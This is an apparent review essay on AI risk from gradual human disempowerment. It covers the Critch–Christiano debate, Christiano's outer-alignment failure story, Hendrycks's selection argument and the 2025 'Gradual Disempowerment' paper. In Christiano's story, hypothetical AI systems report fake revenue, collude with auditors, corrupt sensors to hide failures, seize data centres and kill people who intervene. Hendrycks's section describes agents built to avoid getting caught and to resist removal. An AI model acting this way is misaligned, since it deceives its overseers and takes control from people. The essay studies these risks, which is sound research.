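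This partly answers Christiano's question about why the chief executive does not speak up, since it did and the board chose speed. The answer is weaker later in the story, when the directors' own lives are at stake. An adviser who knows that a client no longer wants the old instruction, and will soon die because of it, would ordinarily speak up again. Christiano wrote that a system which keeps people happy from one decision to the next while drifting away from what they really want is "a paradigm example of being misaligned". He thought the same of a system that takes your property and won't return it when you ask. By the end of the exchange Critch was happy to call the companies misaligned, though he would have said "imperfectly aligned".

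One commenter suggested that Critch and Christiano had different ideas of how hard the check-ins would be. If a small team could realign a company's software in a couple of days, the software has only a slight fault, and competition explains why nobody fixes it. If realigning it takes much of the effort that went into training it, the software is the main problem. In Critch's story, competition can be mostly to blame only if check-ins are easy. But the easier they are, the less a company gains by skipping them, and the easier it should be for rivals to agree to keep them.

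### How much it costs to look after people

Christiano's other main objection was that any growth a company gave up to look after people would be tiny. Researchers call this kind of loss an alignment tax. Suppose the average saver reinvests 99% of their income and you reinvest 95% so that you can spend more on living well. Christiano estimated that by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, your share of it will have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction saved, the loss is smaller, about 31%. Either way, you are thousands of times richer than when you started. Keeping people safe and comfortable would take very little of such a rich economy.

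The calculation assumes that you keep your property. Christiano recognised this, and thought competition was most likely to do harm through insecure property rights, a race to claim resources in space, or war between blocs that save at different rates. He wanted people to think about treaties that would prevent those outcomes, and said the differences between Critch's versions had little bearing on them.

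Critch accepted that supporting humans would take few resources in the long run. He was more worried about the early years, when a small advantage might decide who gets ahead. In his example, two cultures, A and B, both want to preserve human values. Inside A, a group forms that cares only about efficiency, and its automated companies make A more productive. B feels threatened and lets a similar group grow. Each change is too small to alarm the leaders, and by the time they notice, they have little power over these groups.

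Christiano asked why the efficiency group would win, since people who care about human flourishing can also postpone spending and invest in the same profitable factories. Critch's reply relied on a suggestion by Wei Dai, who had commented on Christiano's 2019 post, that groups with uniform values might cooperate better than groups with mixed ones. Critch thought the parts of each culture in charge of production might therefore work together so well that they overwhelmed the cultures they came from.

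Christiano then asked for a concrete example. Suppose the United States and China both have companies that make widgets. An American company that gives its best methods to Chinese competitors will lose money, so competition should weed it out. If it sells those methods at a good price, it is doing what its American owners want. Critch answered that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. But human owners would welcome that deal too, so it gives no advantage to systems that care only about production. Critch then proposed to gather the main confusions into a new post. Christiano's question about where the advantage comes from never got a satisfactory answer in the thread.

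### Perfectly aligned systems and bad bargains

The idea of a failure to bargain is Critch's best argument, and he conceded that he should have put it more plainly in the stories. An invented example shows how such a failure could happen even with perfect alignment. Twenty companies share a river, and each has one owner and an AI system that gives that owner flawless advice. A company can earn an extra £10 million by adopting a cheaper manufacturing process, but each company that does so pollutes the river, which costs each of the twenty owners £1 million. An owner who adopts the process is £9 million better off, whatever the others do. If all twenty adopt it, each gains £10 million, loses £20 million and ends up £10 million worse off, even though no AI system has disobeyed or deceived anyone.

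Kosoy had acknowledged from the beginning that aligned systems with different users might get stuck this way, and Critch confirmed that this was what he meant. Researchers call alignment between one AI system and one user, or one group treated as a unit, *single-single alignment*. Kosoy thought that if people achieved it, they could ask their systems to design better ways of cooperating. The twenty advisers, for example, could foresee the damage to the river and draft a contract. Kosoy considered it plausible, though not established, that solving single-single alignment would also solve the cooperation problem.

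Carl Shulman, who had debated Christiano in 2019, made a similar argument about governments. He put the American economy at more than $20 trillion and China's at more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of more than $130 trillion. He argued that a handful of powers could therefore force everyone else to slow down, since they have invaded small countries for much less serious reasons than preventing human extinction. If AI advisers were honest enough to warn leaders that they were all about to die, Shulman expected the leaders to respond as they have to the threat of nuclear war, which endangers them personally, rather than as they have to climate change.

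This is persuasive about the last stage of the production web, when extinction is close and obvious, but less so about the earlier stages, when no single concession looks fatal and each government gains by being slightly more permissive than its neighbours. Even if advisers foresee a bad outcome, they may not be able to get their clients to trust each other. But Critch never explained why the powers would still fail to agree once extinction was plainly approaching, except to say that it might be too late by then.

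Another commenter tried to defend the flash war scenario by imagining military AI systems that are mostly aligned but bad at bargaining, and that honestly persuade their governments to make threats they will then have to carry out. Shulman doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand over their weapons to such incompetent systems, and expected any AI powerful enough for the job to forecast the danger reasonably well.

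Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that, this century, two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out against its will. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3% at most. Shulman agreed that software from several companies or countries might rebel, but thought that reasonably effective single-single alignment would remove most of the risk in either case. Neither man derived these personal estimates from a model.

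Part of the dispute was about what researchers should work on. Critch expected large technology companies to keep trying to make AI do what they wanted, so he thought a new researcher could do more good by studying how companies and countries might cooperate. Christiano replied that commercial pressure might not be enough to make AI safe, because many customers would be content with systems that merely appeared to do a good job. The boards in Critch's own story accept such systems, which supports Christiano's point.

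### Christiano retells the story as a failure of alignment

On 7 April 2021, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he had written a few months earlier and remembered after reading Critch's post. He said the two stories were similar in many ways. His story, which was not his central forecast, assumes that alignment is harder and that society handles AI more competently than he expected.

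As in the production web, machines run factories, design robots, manage investments and build more factories. People soon cannot understand the designs, so they judge AI systems by results, such as whether accounts grow and cities survive simulated wars. In some early failures, a financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, a factory conspires with its auditors to report revenue that does not exist, and drones in a war game let the enemy take a city but corrupt its communications so that all seems well.

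People respond sensibly by penalising systems for frauds that come to light later, auditing the auditors and installing so many cameras that tampering with one shows up on others. When criminals' drones rob and kidnap people, new rules make the attacks traceable, and the attacks stop. For a while people are healthier, richer and happier by every measure they have. But other machines build and maintain the new safeguards, and people cannot understand those either. AI watchdogs can always produce a frightening story, and eventually nobody can tell a real warning from a false one.

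Finally the machines corrupt the sensors, seize the data centres and replace the training data with images of perfect news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. Each system pursues results that humans will later judge good, and controlling what humans see is the surest way to get that judgement. Alignment researchers call this an *outer* failure, meaning the system pursues the objective it was trained on, but that objective is wrong.

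One reader asked why an inspection system would not earn a reward by exposing the plot. Christiano replied that humans would have to fail to recognise the plan as bad even after someone had pointed out every catch. The plan might depend on tiny machines, or on interactions among computer systems too complicated for people to follow. He considered this one of the more pessimistic parts of the story, and thought that in reality people would probably have more time to solve the problem with AI's help.

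In Christiano's new story, people lose control gradually, but it ends in a takeover. The story connects the two parts of his 2019 account, because a system pursuing a proxy now has a reason to seize power: people who can switch off the cameras or change how they score the machines threaten its score. Christiano also explains more fully why repairs fail. Automatic improvements to the sensors can only optimise what people can already measure, and thinking of new things to measure takes human insight, which is too slow.

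Critch asked which machines in the story were misaligned, since he could not tell whether Christiano meant particular systems or the whole economy. Christiano answered that all the machines were misaligned. For example, aligned watchdogs would explain the danger as well as they could and suggest policies to avoid it, but the ones in the story frighten or comfort people depending on what people have asked for. He denied that the disaster resulted from the combined effects of machines that were each trying to help.

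Coordination also fails in Christiano's story, though. At one stage people could still shut the system down but, as in the 2019 story, no country can do so alone without putting itself at a serious disadvantage. When a reader suggested that AI negotiators could help countries agree to a halt, Christiano agreed this was feasible and might be the easiest way to avoid the disaster.

Rohin Shah, who reviewed both stories for a newsletter on alignment research, concluded that neither would be very plausible if people made much better progress on either intent alignment or coordination. Critch wrote, "Yes, I agree with this." He still thought too few researchers worked on cooperation, but he had accepted that the production web would be unlikely in a world that had largely solved intent alignment.

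## 2021 to 2024: what had been added before the 2025 paper

In June 2021, two months after Christiano published his second story, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reported what other researchers thought of his first. The survey went out in August 2020 to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, who worked independently or at organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Open Philanthropy, and 75 of them answered.

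Clarke and colleagues asked survey respondents to suppose that AI had already led to an existential catastrophe, defined broadly enough to include a world where people survive but fall permanently and drastically short of their potential. They then divided 100% probability among five scenarios and "other".

| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world |
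| Christiano's Part II | Many AI systems turn out to seek influence, and humans die out or lose all influence |
| Christiano's Part I | AI systems pursue easily measured goals, and humans permanently lose some influence, without either of the outcomes above |
| War | AI developments make a war between humans catastrophic |
| Misuse | Someone deliberately uses AI to cause a catastrophe, outside such a war |

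The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%. Part I, the only scenario in which humans lose influence to AI without a takeover, therefore got about as much weight as the sudden takeover by one system. The median total for the first three scenarios was 50%, which is more than their separate medians add up to, because medians don't sum the way averages do. Two of those three scenarios are takeovers, so takeover in general still got more weight than slow failure.

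Respondents disagreed widely, and their median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. They may also have imagined Part I differently from Christiano, its author. He later said that power-seeking by AI systems was the main way Part I would become permanent, and the survey's definition excludes most such cases. Respondents who gave Part I a tenth of the total presumably thought it could become permanent for some other reason.

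The survey did not include the production web as an option, because it went out seven months before Critch published that scenario. "Other" had the highest median, 20%, and most of the scenarios that people described under it had never appeared in public. The respondents already studied the dangers of AI. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (2021) contrasts them with the technical AI researchers in a survey from 2012 to 2014, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at around 7%. So people in the small field of AI safety took slow failure seriously well before 2025, but they had written much less about it than about superintelligence. Clarke and colleagues recommended that researchers work out the neglected scenarios in more detail.

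### Selection among machines

Christiano had asked Critch why systems aimed only at production would outgrow systems that work for people. In March 2023, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety proposed an answer from biology in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He explains that natural selection operates wherever the members of a population differ, later members resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems are likely to meet all three conditions, because companies adapt them to different jobs, build new versions from old ones, and copy whatever works.

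Careful companies might tell their AI agents never to break the law, while careless companies tell theirs not to get caught. Hendrycks expects the careless companies' agents to do better in general, because they can do everything the others can and can also break the law when it is profitable. He expects other companies to then adopt them.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10% of companies start with the careless kind, and that with each new version its use grows 5% faster than that of the careful kind. It reaches half of all companies after about 45 versions and 99% after about 139. If new versions come out monthly, it reaches half in less than four years and 99% in less than twelve. But if fines and lost customers make its use grow 5% more slowly than that of the careful kind, its share shrinks instead. All three conditions hold in both cases. They guarantee that something will spread,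 but customers, courts and regulators strongly influence what spreads.

Hendrycks's evidence that competition favours the wrong traits comes from the history of AI. The chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later systems, which taught themselves, were far more capable but much harder to understand, and developers chose them anyway. This shows that competition can lead developers to give up a safety property, but it is weaker evidence that people would keep choosing systems they knew were harming them.

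A second example is selection for systems that are hard to remove. If one program is easy to switch off and another is built into a company's daily work, people will switch off the first more readily. Over the years, the programs still running will tend to be the ones people cannot easily do without. Clarke's readers had objected that a slow failure could become permanent only if AI systems resisted correction. Selection could produce something close to resistance in programs that have no goal of surviving, although people could still remove them with enough effort.

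Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it helps a system spread at the expense of others, whatever the system intends. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on the same argument, counts an AI system that puts people out of work as selfish even if it has no concept of humans. The power loom would also be selfish by that definition. The argument that AI systems will be selfish in this sense is fairly convincing, but it doesn't show that they will have the selfish motives the word suggests.

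Bostrom had considered evolution among machine minds in a remote future in 2002, and Hendrycks applied the idea to products that companies were already selling. In Critch's story, competition eliminates slow companies. Hendrycks added that competition also shapes the machines, because companies copy the successful machines, so harmful traits could spread even if nobody designed them and no single developer's training favoured them.

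### Companies that no longer need people

Critch returned to the production web in June 2023 in *TASRA*, written with the computer scientist Stuart Russell (Critch and Russell, 2023). *TASRA* sorts the harms AI could do to whole societies by who is accountable for them. It uses the term "diffusion of responsibility" for cases where no single group, such as a company or an army, is mainly responsible for the technology. Five other types cover groups that misjudge the effects of their AI, ignore them or intend harm. Its real-world example of diffuse responsibility is the 2010 "flash crash", when trading programs from many firms together wiped more than a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. People were able to reverse the damage afterwards.

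Their stories about diffuse responsibility include the production web, with two changes. The automated companies now learn their objectives by imitating human business leaders, and so pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status. This partly explains why the companies would fail to serve their owners, since human executives also sometimes build empires that do little for shareholders. The ending is also less certain. In the best case, people shut the companies down but then face decades of hardship and possibly famine. In the worst case, people go to war with the companies, or humanity dies out before it can organise a defence.

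Critch and Russell also state more exactly why the companies become dangerous. Once the companies supply one another, they no longer need people as workers or customers, and so have no "production- or consumption-driven incentive to protect human well-being". Alexander had made this point in 2014 about a single coffee plantation, but Critch and Russell made it about a self-sufficient group of industries, a year and a half before the 2025 paper. That paper says that one of their types matches its own scenario.

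Human dependence on the companies makes them hard to stop. Critch and Russell compare humans to ants that feed on acacia trees until they can digest nothing else, and then have to spend their lives protecting the trees.

Some of the vocabulary used in 2025 was also already in print. In another story by Critch and Russell, employers and police use the same program to predict who will be arrested. People who resemble past offenders can't find work, so more of them steal, and their arrests seem to confirm the program's predictions. Critch and Russell call these people "disempowered" and claim that the same could happen to "all of humanity".

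### States and culture

Critch and Russell treat governments mostly as regulators that struggle to keep up, and do not ask why a government looks after its citizens. MacInnes and co-authors addressed a related question in *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024). According to Kulveit and colleagues, the article argues that competition between states strongly influences how far they support human flourishing. A technology that seems beneficial may leave people worse off if it makes unequal states more competitive, because under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

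For example, a state might give its farmers land and votes because it needs them as willing soldiers, while its neighbour rules by force. If someone then invents a weapon that lets a few hundred guards defeat an army of farmers, the first state can reorganise itself like its neighbour or risk being conquered by it. The farmers lose their privileges either way.

This step extends competitive pressure from how companies make decisions to how states treat their own people. Allan Dafoe had already made the general argument in 2015 that economic and military competition limits what societies can choose in the long run. The argument depends on competition between states, so it doesn't explain why a state without serious competitors would treat its citizens worse, even if it no longer needed them.

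Earlier work also covered culture. Kulveit and colleagues report that Robin Hanson argued in 2023 and 2024 that societies have lost some of the feedback that used to favour customs that are good for people, and so could drift into disaster. Hendrycks had written that ideas can spread while harming the people who hold them. His example is Nazism, which promised to benefit Germans and led to the deaths of millions of them. He used it to show that selection works outside biology, and did not discuss what would happen to culture once machines produced most of it.

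### Small harms that add up

By 2024 many researchers treated existential risk and the everyday harms of AI, such as disinformation, surveillance and biased decisions, as separate subjects. In 2022 Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen had argued in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that AI well below human level belongs in discussions of existential risk. In January 2024 the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposed in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* a specific path from everyday harms to existential catastrophe. Under this "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over a long period until a shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

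Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2035. People can no longer tell fake videos from real ones. Criminals break into homes through smart mirrors and refrigerators, governments watch nearly everyone, and AI has filled the financial markets with deceptive products. None of this threatens humanity's survival. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents at once. The markets crash because they were already unstable. Riots break out, and years of disinformation make it hard to restore order. Governments are too busy at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

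Kasirzadeh added the claim that harms in separate areas make one another worse. Better protected markets or a more trusting public might have survived the blackout. Christiano's Part II also ends with a shock that sets off a general breakdown, but there the danger comes from AI systems that seek influence. Kasirzadeh's account does not need such systems. Much of the harm before the blackout comes from people using AI against other people, so the account is more about how civilisation collapses than about how control passes to machines. Kasirzadeh cites neither Christiano's 2019 post nor Critch's 2021 post.

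One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its long-term prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing the spread and economic effects of Covid-19. Covid shows how far a shock can travel, but most societies recovered from it, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be irreversible. Kasirzadeh suggests testing the hypothesis with computer simulations, but the paper does not include any.

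### Critch's forecast of October 2024

On 12 October 2024, in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) gave a much gloomier forecast than he had in 2021. He saw about a 35% chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems and die out as a result. AGI means AI that can do roughly any mental work a human can. He saw an additional 50% chance that people would keep control at first, then gradually hand the Earth over to AGI and die out through pollution, exhausted resources, war or all three. He placed 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040, with the last humans dying between 2040 and 2050.

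Critch confirmed to a reader that the two risks don't overlap, so the total is 85%. On his figures, humanity has a 65% chance of surviving the arrival of AGI, but if it does, it still has about a 77% chance of dying out afterwards (50 divided by 65). In 2021 he had put the chance of gradual extinction this century at 10% or more. Neither figure comes from a model, so the increase shows little beyond how much his opinion changed.

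He called the second process "industrial dehumanization". Industries that machines need, such as mining, construction and manufacturing, would grow, while industries that serve only humans, such as healthcare, farming and education, would shrink. This is the production web with a new cause. Critch expected 1% to 10% of people to accept the replacement of humanity by machines, an attitude he called successionism. Some would care only about their own goals, some would dislike humanity, and others would think of AI systems as our children. He based this partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, and thought that more than 1% of AI developers, perhaps as many as 10%, felt this way.

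In 2021, Christiano had asked why a company that obeyed its owners would destroy them. In the 2024 version, some owners are successionists, who don't mind being destroyed. Critch had agreed in 2021 that obedient AI would make the production web unlikely, but it would not prevent this process, because it would also obey successionists.

A reader replied that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction. The reader thought the hard part would be agreeing that extinction was coming and deciding what to do about it, and that AI could help with both during the years a gradual process allows. Critch's forecast requires the successionist minority to keep gaining power over everyone else. He does not show why that would happen, and in 2021 he also did not show why groups that care only about efficiency would win.

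Critch's remedy was to keep the industries that serve humans rich and politically influential, and he had co-founded a healthcare company partly for this reason. Another reader asked how people could protect those industries after losing all economic, political and military power. Critch answered that humans must keep some power over machines "almost by definition" if they are to survive, and that they still have some in healthcare because they are its final customers. But that power would shrink along with people's wages.

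## 2025: the argument that institutions serve people because they need them

In October 2024, Critch worried about industries that no longer needed people. Three months later, Kulveit and colleagues extended the worry to whole economies, cultures and states. In July 2025, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) presented a peer-reviewed version at the International Conference on Machine Learning as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

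The argument has six steps:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also implicitly, because the systems depend on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
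4. Where a system already rewards things that harm people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can spread to the rest.
6. If several of them drift away from human interests together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to stay alive.

### Two reasons to build a school

A government may build schools because voters demand them, which is deliberate influence. It may also build them because it needs clerks, engineers and soldiers who can read. Kulveit and colleagues call this second kind of influence *implicit alignment*, and it would remain even if the government abolished elections. If machines could do these jobs, only the voters' influence would remain.

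Kulveit and colleagues think implicit alignment may matter more than voting, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it. That also makes the idea hard to test, because historians can study many societies without elections but none without workers.

States have seized property, revoked rights and led people into genocide, and "Gradual Disempowerment" does not claim that present institutions are just. But even the worst regimes needed people to grow food and guard prisons, so a regime that failed to meet its people's basic needs would eventually collapse. A regime that ran on machines could survive without meeting those needs.

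### The economy: wages, spending and decisions

In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Ordinary people therefore earn and spend most of the money, so companies have to offer what people want. If AI does the work, the money goes to whoever owns or controls the AI, and companies have less reason to serve people who cannot pay.

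Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and the workers they displaced could usually move to more complicated ones. A calculator does arithmetic, for example, but a person still has to decide what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over those decisions too, which would leave displaced workers with no more complicated tasks to move to.

People also steer the economy through their decisions at work. A supermarket buyer chooses one supplier over another, and a manager decides whom to hire. As companies hand such decisions to software, fewer decisions reflect what any person prefers. People also become less able to put deliberate pressure on companies. A company with no human staff faces no strikes, and it does not need to recruit people for work that most find repugnant.

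Kulveit and colleagues, like Critch, expect competition to force this change even on companies whose managers dislike it. They add that the law also encourages it, because employers must pay a minimum wage and social security contributions for human workers, and few comparable rules apply to AI.

The expectation that AI will replace workers could by itself speed up their replacement. A student who thinks software will soon translate contracts has little reason to spend five years learning legal German, and law firms have little reason to train her. Ten years later there are few translators left, so the firms need the software even if it is worse than a good translator would have been.

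### Culture: ideas that no longer need human hosts

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, for beliefs, habits and values as well as art. They describe it in evolutionary terms, as ideas that compete for people's attention and spread if they succeed. Some spread because they are useful, like a good recipe, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses. But every idea has needed living people to carry it, which limits how harmful it can be. Duvenaud, a co-author, later gave the careers charity 80,000 Hours the example of the Cathars, whom he described as a Christian sect that rejected violence and sex. A group like that has trouble defending itself and raises few children.

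AI systems can themselves write, recommend and pass on ideas, so an idea could spread because machines reproduce it easily, even if it is useless or harmful to people.

The paper's early example is Sydney, a character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in early 2023, becoming emotional, defensive and occasionally hostile. Users posted the conversations online, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues say that Sydney did little harm. It is also an imperfect example of an idea that can spread without people, because it spread largely through people who found it fascinating. A stronger example would be an idea that AI systems passed to one another while people took no interest.

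Speed is a separate danger, even if people remain the audience. A propagandist could use AI to test thousands of versions of a conspiracy theory and keep the most persuasive. Societies took decades to learn to distrust spam and to worry about addictive social media, and they might not have that long to learn about the next problem.

Even so, people would have good reasons to let AI into their lives. AI companions offer patience and affection that other people often have no time to give. Later, if much of social life happens through AI systems, anyone who avoids them will be left out.

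### States: tax, force and law

A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive. It also needs soldiers and police, so it cannot do too much harm to their families. Officers may refuse an order to shoot at a crowd. Officials and judges can use their discretion when a rule would have absurd results.

AI could do all these jobs. Taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages. An automated army would not refuse orders, and automated surveillance could find the organisers of a protest before it began. AI systems could also draft laws too complicated for citizens to understand without AI help. Competition with rivals would push governments to automate, and many would welcome AI officials that never take bribes or build up a following of their own.

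Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to a *rentier state*, which gets most of its money from sources such as oil. Its rulers can use that money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Its citizens pay little tax and tend to be less involved in politics.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with nearly all of the paper but doubts that taxation matters so much. He gives more weight to people's ability to stop working or to rebel. If governments are responsive because they need taxes, the dangerous moment comes when office workers lose their jobs, but if the threat of rebellion matters more, it comes when machines replace soldiers and police, which could be much later.

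### Relative and absolute disempowerment

*Relative disempowerment* means that people may be well off but have less and less influence. The paper's example is many Indigenous cultures in North America. Their artists have better tools than their ancestors had, digital media bring their work to more people, and tribes have closer ties with one another. Yet these cultures have little influence on the countries around them. Human culture could flourish in the same way while machines produced and consumed most new culture.

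*Absolute disempowerment* means that people can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. For example, if a data centre operator can earn more from a field and its electricity supply than a farmer can, the operator will outbid the farmer. If this happens everywhere, people on fixed incomes may be unable to buy food, even though the economy is richer than it has ever been. They might still have plenty of cheap entertainment, since making films and games by machine takes far less land than growing food.

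Relative disempowerment can occur without absolute disempowerment, because a tiny share of a huge economy can buy a comfortable life, as Christiano argued against Critch in 2021. It becomes absolute only if people must also compete with machines for something that economic growth cannot produce more of, such as land, and lose the political power to reserve some of it for themselves.

### How a remedy can shift the burden

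Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between the economy, government and public opinion can do harm as well as good. They might let a healthy government correct a failing economy, or public opinion correct a failing government. But they also allowed tobacco companies, for decades, to use their money to influence both laws and people's attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing workers could do the same, and the more workers they replaced, the more money they would have for lobbying.

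A remedy can also leave people dependent on whatever provides it, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. Their main example is a state that supports its citizens with the proceeds of AI. The table shows how this might work, using invented figures for a country where AI has doubled output and reduced wages by 90%, and the government taxes company profits to make up what households have lost.

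| Illustrative figures, billions a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| National output | 250 | 500 |
| Wages before tax | 150 | 15 |
| Tax on wages | 50 | 5 |
| Tax on household spending | 20 | 20 |
| Tax on company profits | 12 | 147 |
| Other revenue | 18 | 18 |
| **Total revenue** | **100** | **190** |
| State payments to households | 10 | 100 |
| Household income after tax and payments | 110 | 110 |

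Households have as much money as before, and the government still spends 90 billion on public services. But 91% of household income now comes from the state, up from 9%. Company profits supply 77% of the government's revenue, up from 12%, so a minister who wants to regulate AI companies has to consider what happens to the budget if they leave.

The government also has less financial reason to invest in people. Suppose better schools would cost 4 billion a year and raise wages by 10%. Before automation, the higher wages would have brought in an extra 5 billion in tax, more than covering the cost. After automation, they would bring in only 0.5 billion. A month-long general strike would once have cost the government about 4 billion in tax on wages, but would now cost it about 0.4 billion. Cutting payments to households by a tenth would save it about 8 billion a year, after allowing for lower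 sales taxes.

The government won't necessarily cut the payments, because voters might throw it out if it did. But everyone's income now depends on voters keeping control of the state at a time when the state needs them less.

Other remedies have similar trade-offs. A government could restrict harmful AI-made propaganda, but that would give officials more power over what people can say and hear. Citizens could demand more direct control of the government, but whoever was best at manipulating public opinion would then have more influence over policy.

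### What aligned AI would leave unsolved

Kulveit and colleagues claim that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. Every system could do what its operator asked while society moved away from what people want. Duvenaud's example in the 80,000 Hours interview is online video. Viewers regret the time they spend on clickbait, and its makers know what they are producing, but anyone who makes thoughtful videos instead loses viewers. Even if everyone involved had a perfectly obedient AI system, clickbait would still pay better.

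Mowshowitz points out that in this scenario AI systems don't have to misunderstand instructions, rebel or conspire. But he thinks the paper should have stated the assumption that owners will increasingly let AI systems act without supervision, as the boards do in Critch's production web. If owners instead kept directing their systems closely, power might pass from most people to a few, but humans would still hold it.

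The paper suggests that researchers could track AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, along with the fraction of major business decisions AI makes, the amount of popular content people still create, and the complexity of new laws. It also suggests that governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI systems may own, and tax the revenue they generate. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and countries without the rule may grow faster.

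"Gradual Disempowerment" also suggests ways to give people more influence, such as faster democratic procedures, better forecasting tools, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests at machine speed. For the long run, it calls for research on the unsolved problem of "ecosystem alignment", meaning how to keep a whole society of people and machines serving human values.

Kulveit and colleagues recommend taxing AI revenue to support people. This fits poorly with the rest of their paper, where a state that does this is the main example of a shifted burden. They would use some of the money to subsidise human work in important sectors, which might help to keep people involved. But if the state does not need that work, it can stop paying for it at any time.

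"Gradual Disempowerment" acknowledges that its proposals amount to little, and says that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. Mowshowitz is even more pessimistic about the proposals, and asks what anyone would do after measuring the problem. He adds that an AI system could get round a ban on owning property by paying a person to own things on its behalf. He thinks preventing companies from using powerful AI would be much harder than preventing them from building it.

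### Millidge on owning the machines

In May 2024, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that owning companies would not keep people in control. This challenges the view that people need not fear losing their wages because they own the companies and could live on the profits. The essay became part of the 2025 debate after Millidge reposted it on LessWrong, and Kulveit and colleagues cite it.

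Millidge compares humanity to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital and ran the government, yet within one or two centuries they had lost their dominance, often peacefully. The new fortunes came from factories, mines and railways. Aristocrats could have invested in these, but many of the best businesses began with a small loan and grew on their own earnings, so outsiders had little to buy. Landowners also couldn't charge a manufacturer the full value of a site, because only the manufacturer knew how much a factory there would earn.

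Another problem is that investors today know far less about a company than its managers do. If the managers were AI systems that thought faster than any shareholder, the shareholders might own the company on paper but have almost no say in what it did.

Small losses would also build up. If newcomers take 1% of the original owners' share in each round of growth, that share halves after 69 rounds and falls to a tenth after about 230. Millidge thinks that existing owners capture less than half of the value growth creates. Owners who kept only half their share in each round would have less than 1% of their original share after seven rounds. Millidge does not say how long a round lasts, except that faster growth makes it shorter.

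However, the manufacturers who overtook the aristocrats were people. Humanity's share falls only if wealth passes to AI systems that hold it for themselves. Millidge recognises this, and even thinks that companies have little direct incentive to build such independent systems. The essay proposes preventing them from appearing by ensuring that no population of AI systems can copy itself, trade and cover its own costs.

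Millidge is also more optimistic than Kulveit and colleagues about how people would live. He expects the transition to take decades or even centuries, during which most people could become far richer. He thinks people would keep political power longer than economic power, and that welfare states would share out some of the gains. Kulveit and colleagues have less faith in this protection, since they argue that the state looks after people largely because of the work people do.

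### Drago and Laine on the intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), an essay series published in April, focuses on the powerful. Economists speak of a "resource curse" when a country rich in oil or minerals neglects its people because its rulers can get their income from those resources. Drago and Laine expect artificial general intelligence to have the same effect, because governments and companies that get their income from AI will have little reason to pay people, educate them or keep them healthy.

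In this version, humans probably control the powerful organisations, at least for a while. The immediate danger is that a few people will rule everyone else, and outsiders will have no way to rise by talent or hard work. Kulveit and colleagues are more concerned that even the people at the top will lose control.

Drago and Laine describe the early stages in more detail than the other authors do. A large office-based company first hires fewer graduates, because AI does the junior work. It then stops hiring them and waits for a recession before laying off the juniors it still has. Better systems replace one layer of managers after another until only the top executives remain, and some boards may eventually replace them too.

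Drago and Laine also say the curse will be taking hold when governments depend on AI companies for revenue about as much as Norway or Saudi Arabia depends on oil. Oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The imaginary country in the table above, at 77%, would be well past this warning sign.

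Dependence on one source of income does not determine how a government behaves. Norway had a strong democracy before it found oil, and its people have benefited enormously from the oil. Oman's rulers expanded public services quickly, while Equatorial Guinea's rulers left most people in poverty despite similar resource income per person. Drago and Laine accept research that attributes Oman's generosity to its rulers' fear of revolt. They expect surveillance and armed drones to remove that fear, so they put their hopes in democracy.

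Drago and Laine's plan has three parts. Governments should pay for defences against engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape control, so that a disaster does not become an excuse to put all AI in a few hands. Developers should build tools that make people better at their jobs, and spread them widely. Reformers should tie institutions more closely to ordinary citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think preventing disempowerment would require international coordination and comprehensive regulation, while Drago and Laine distrust any authority strong enough to control AI worldwide.

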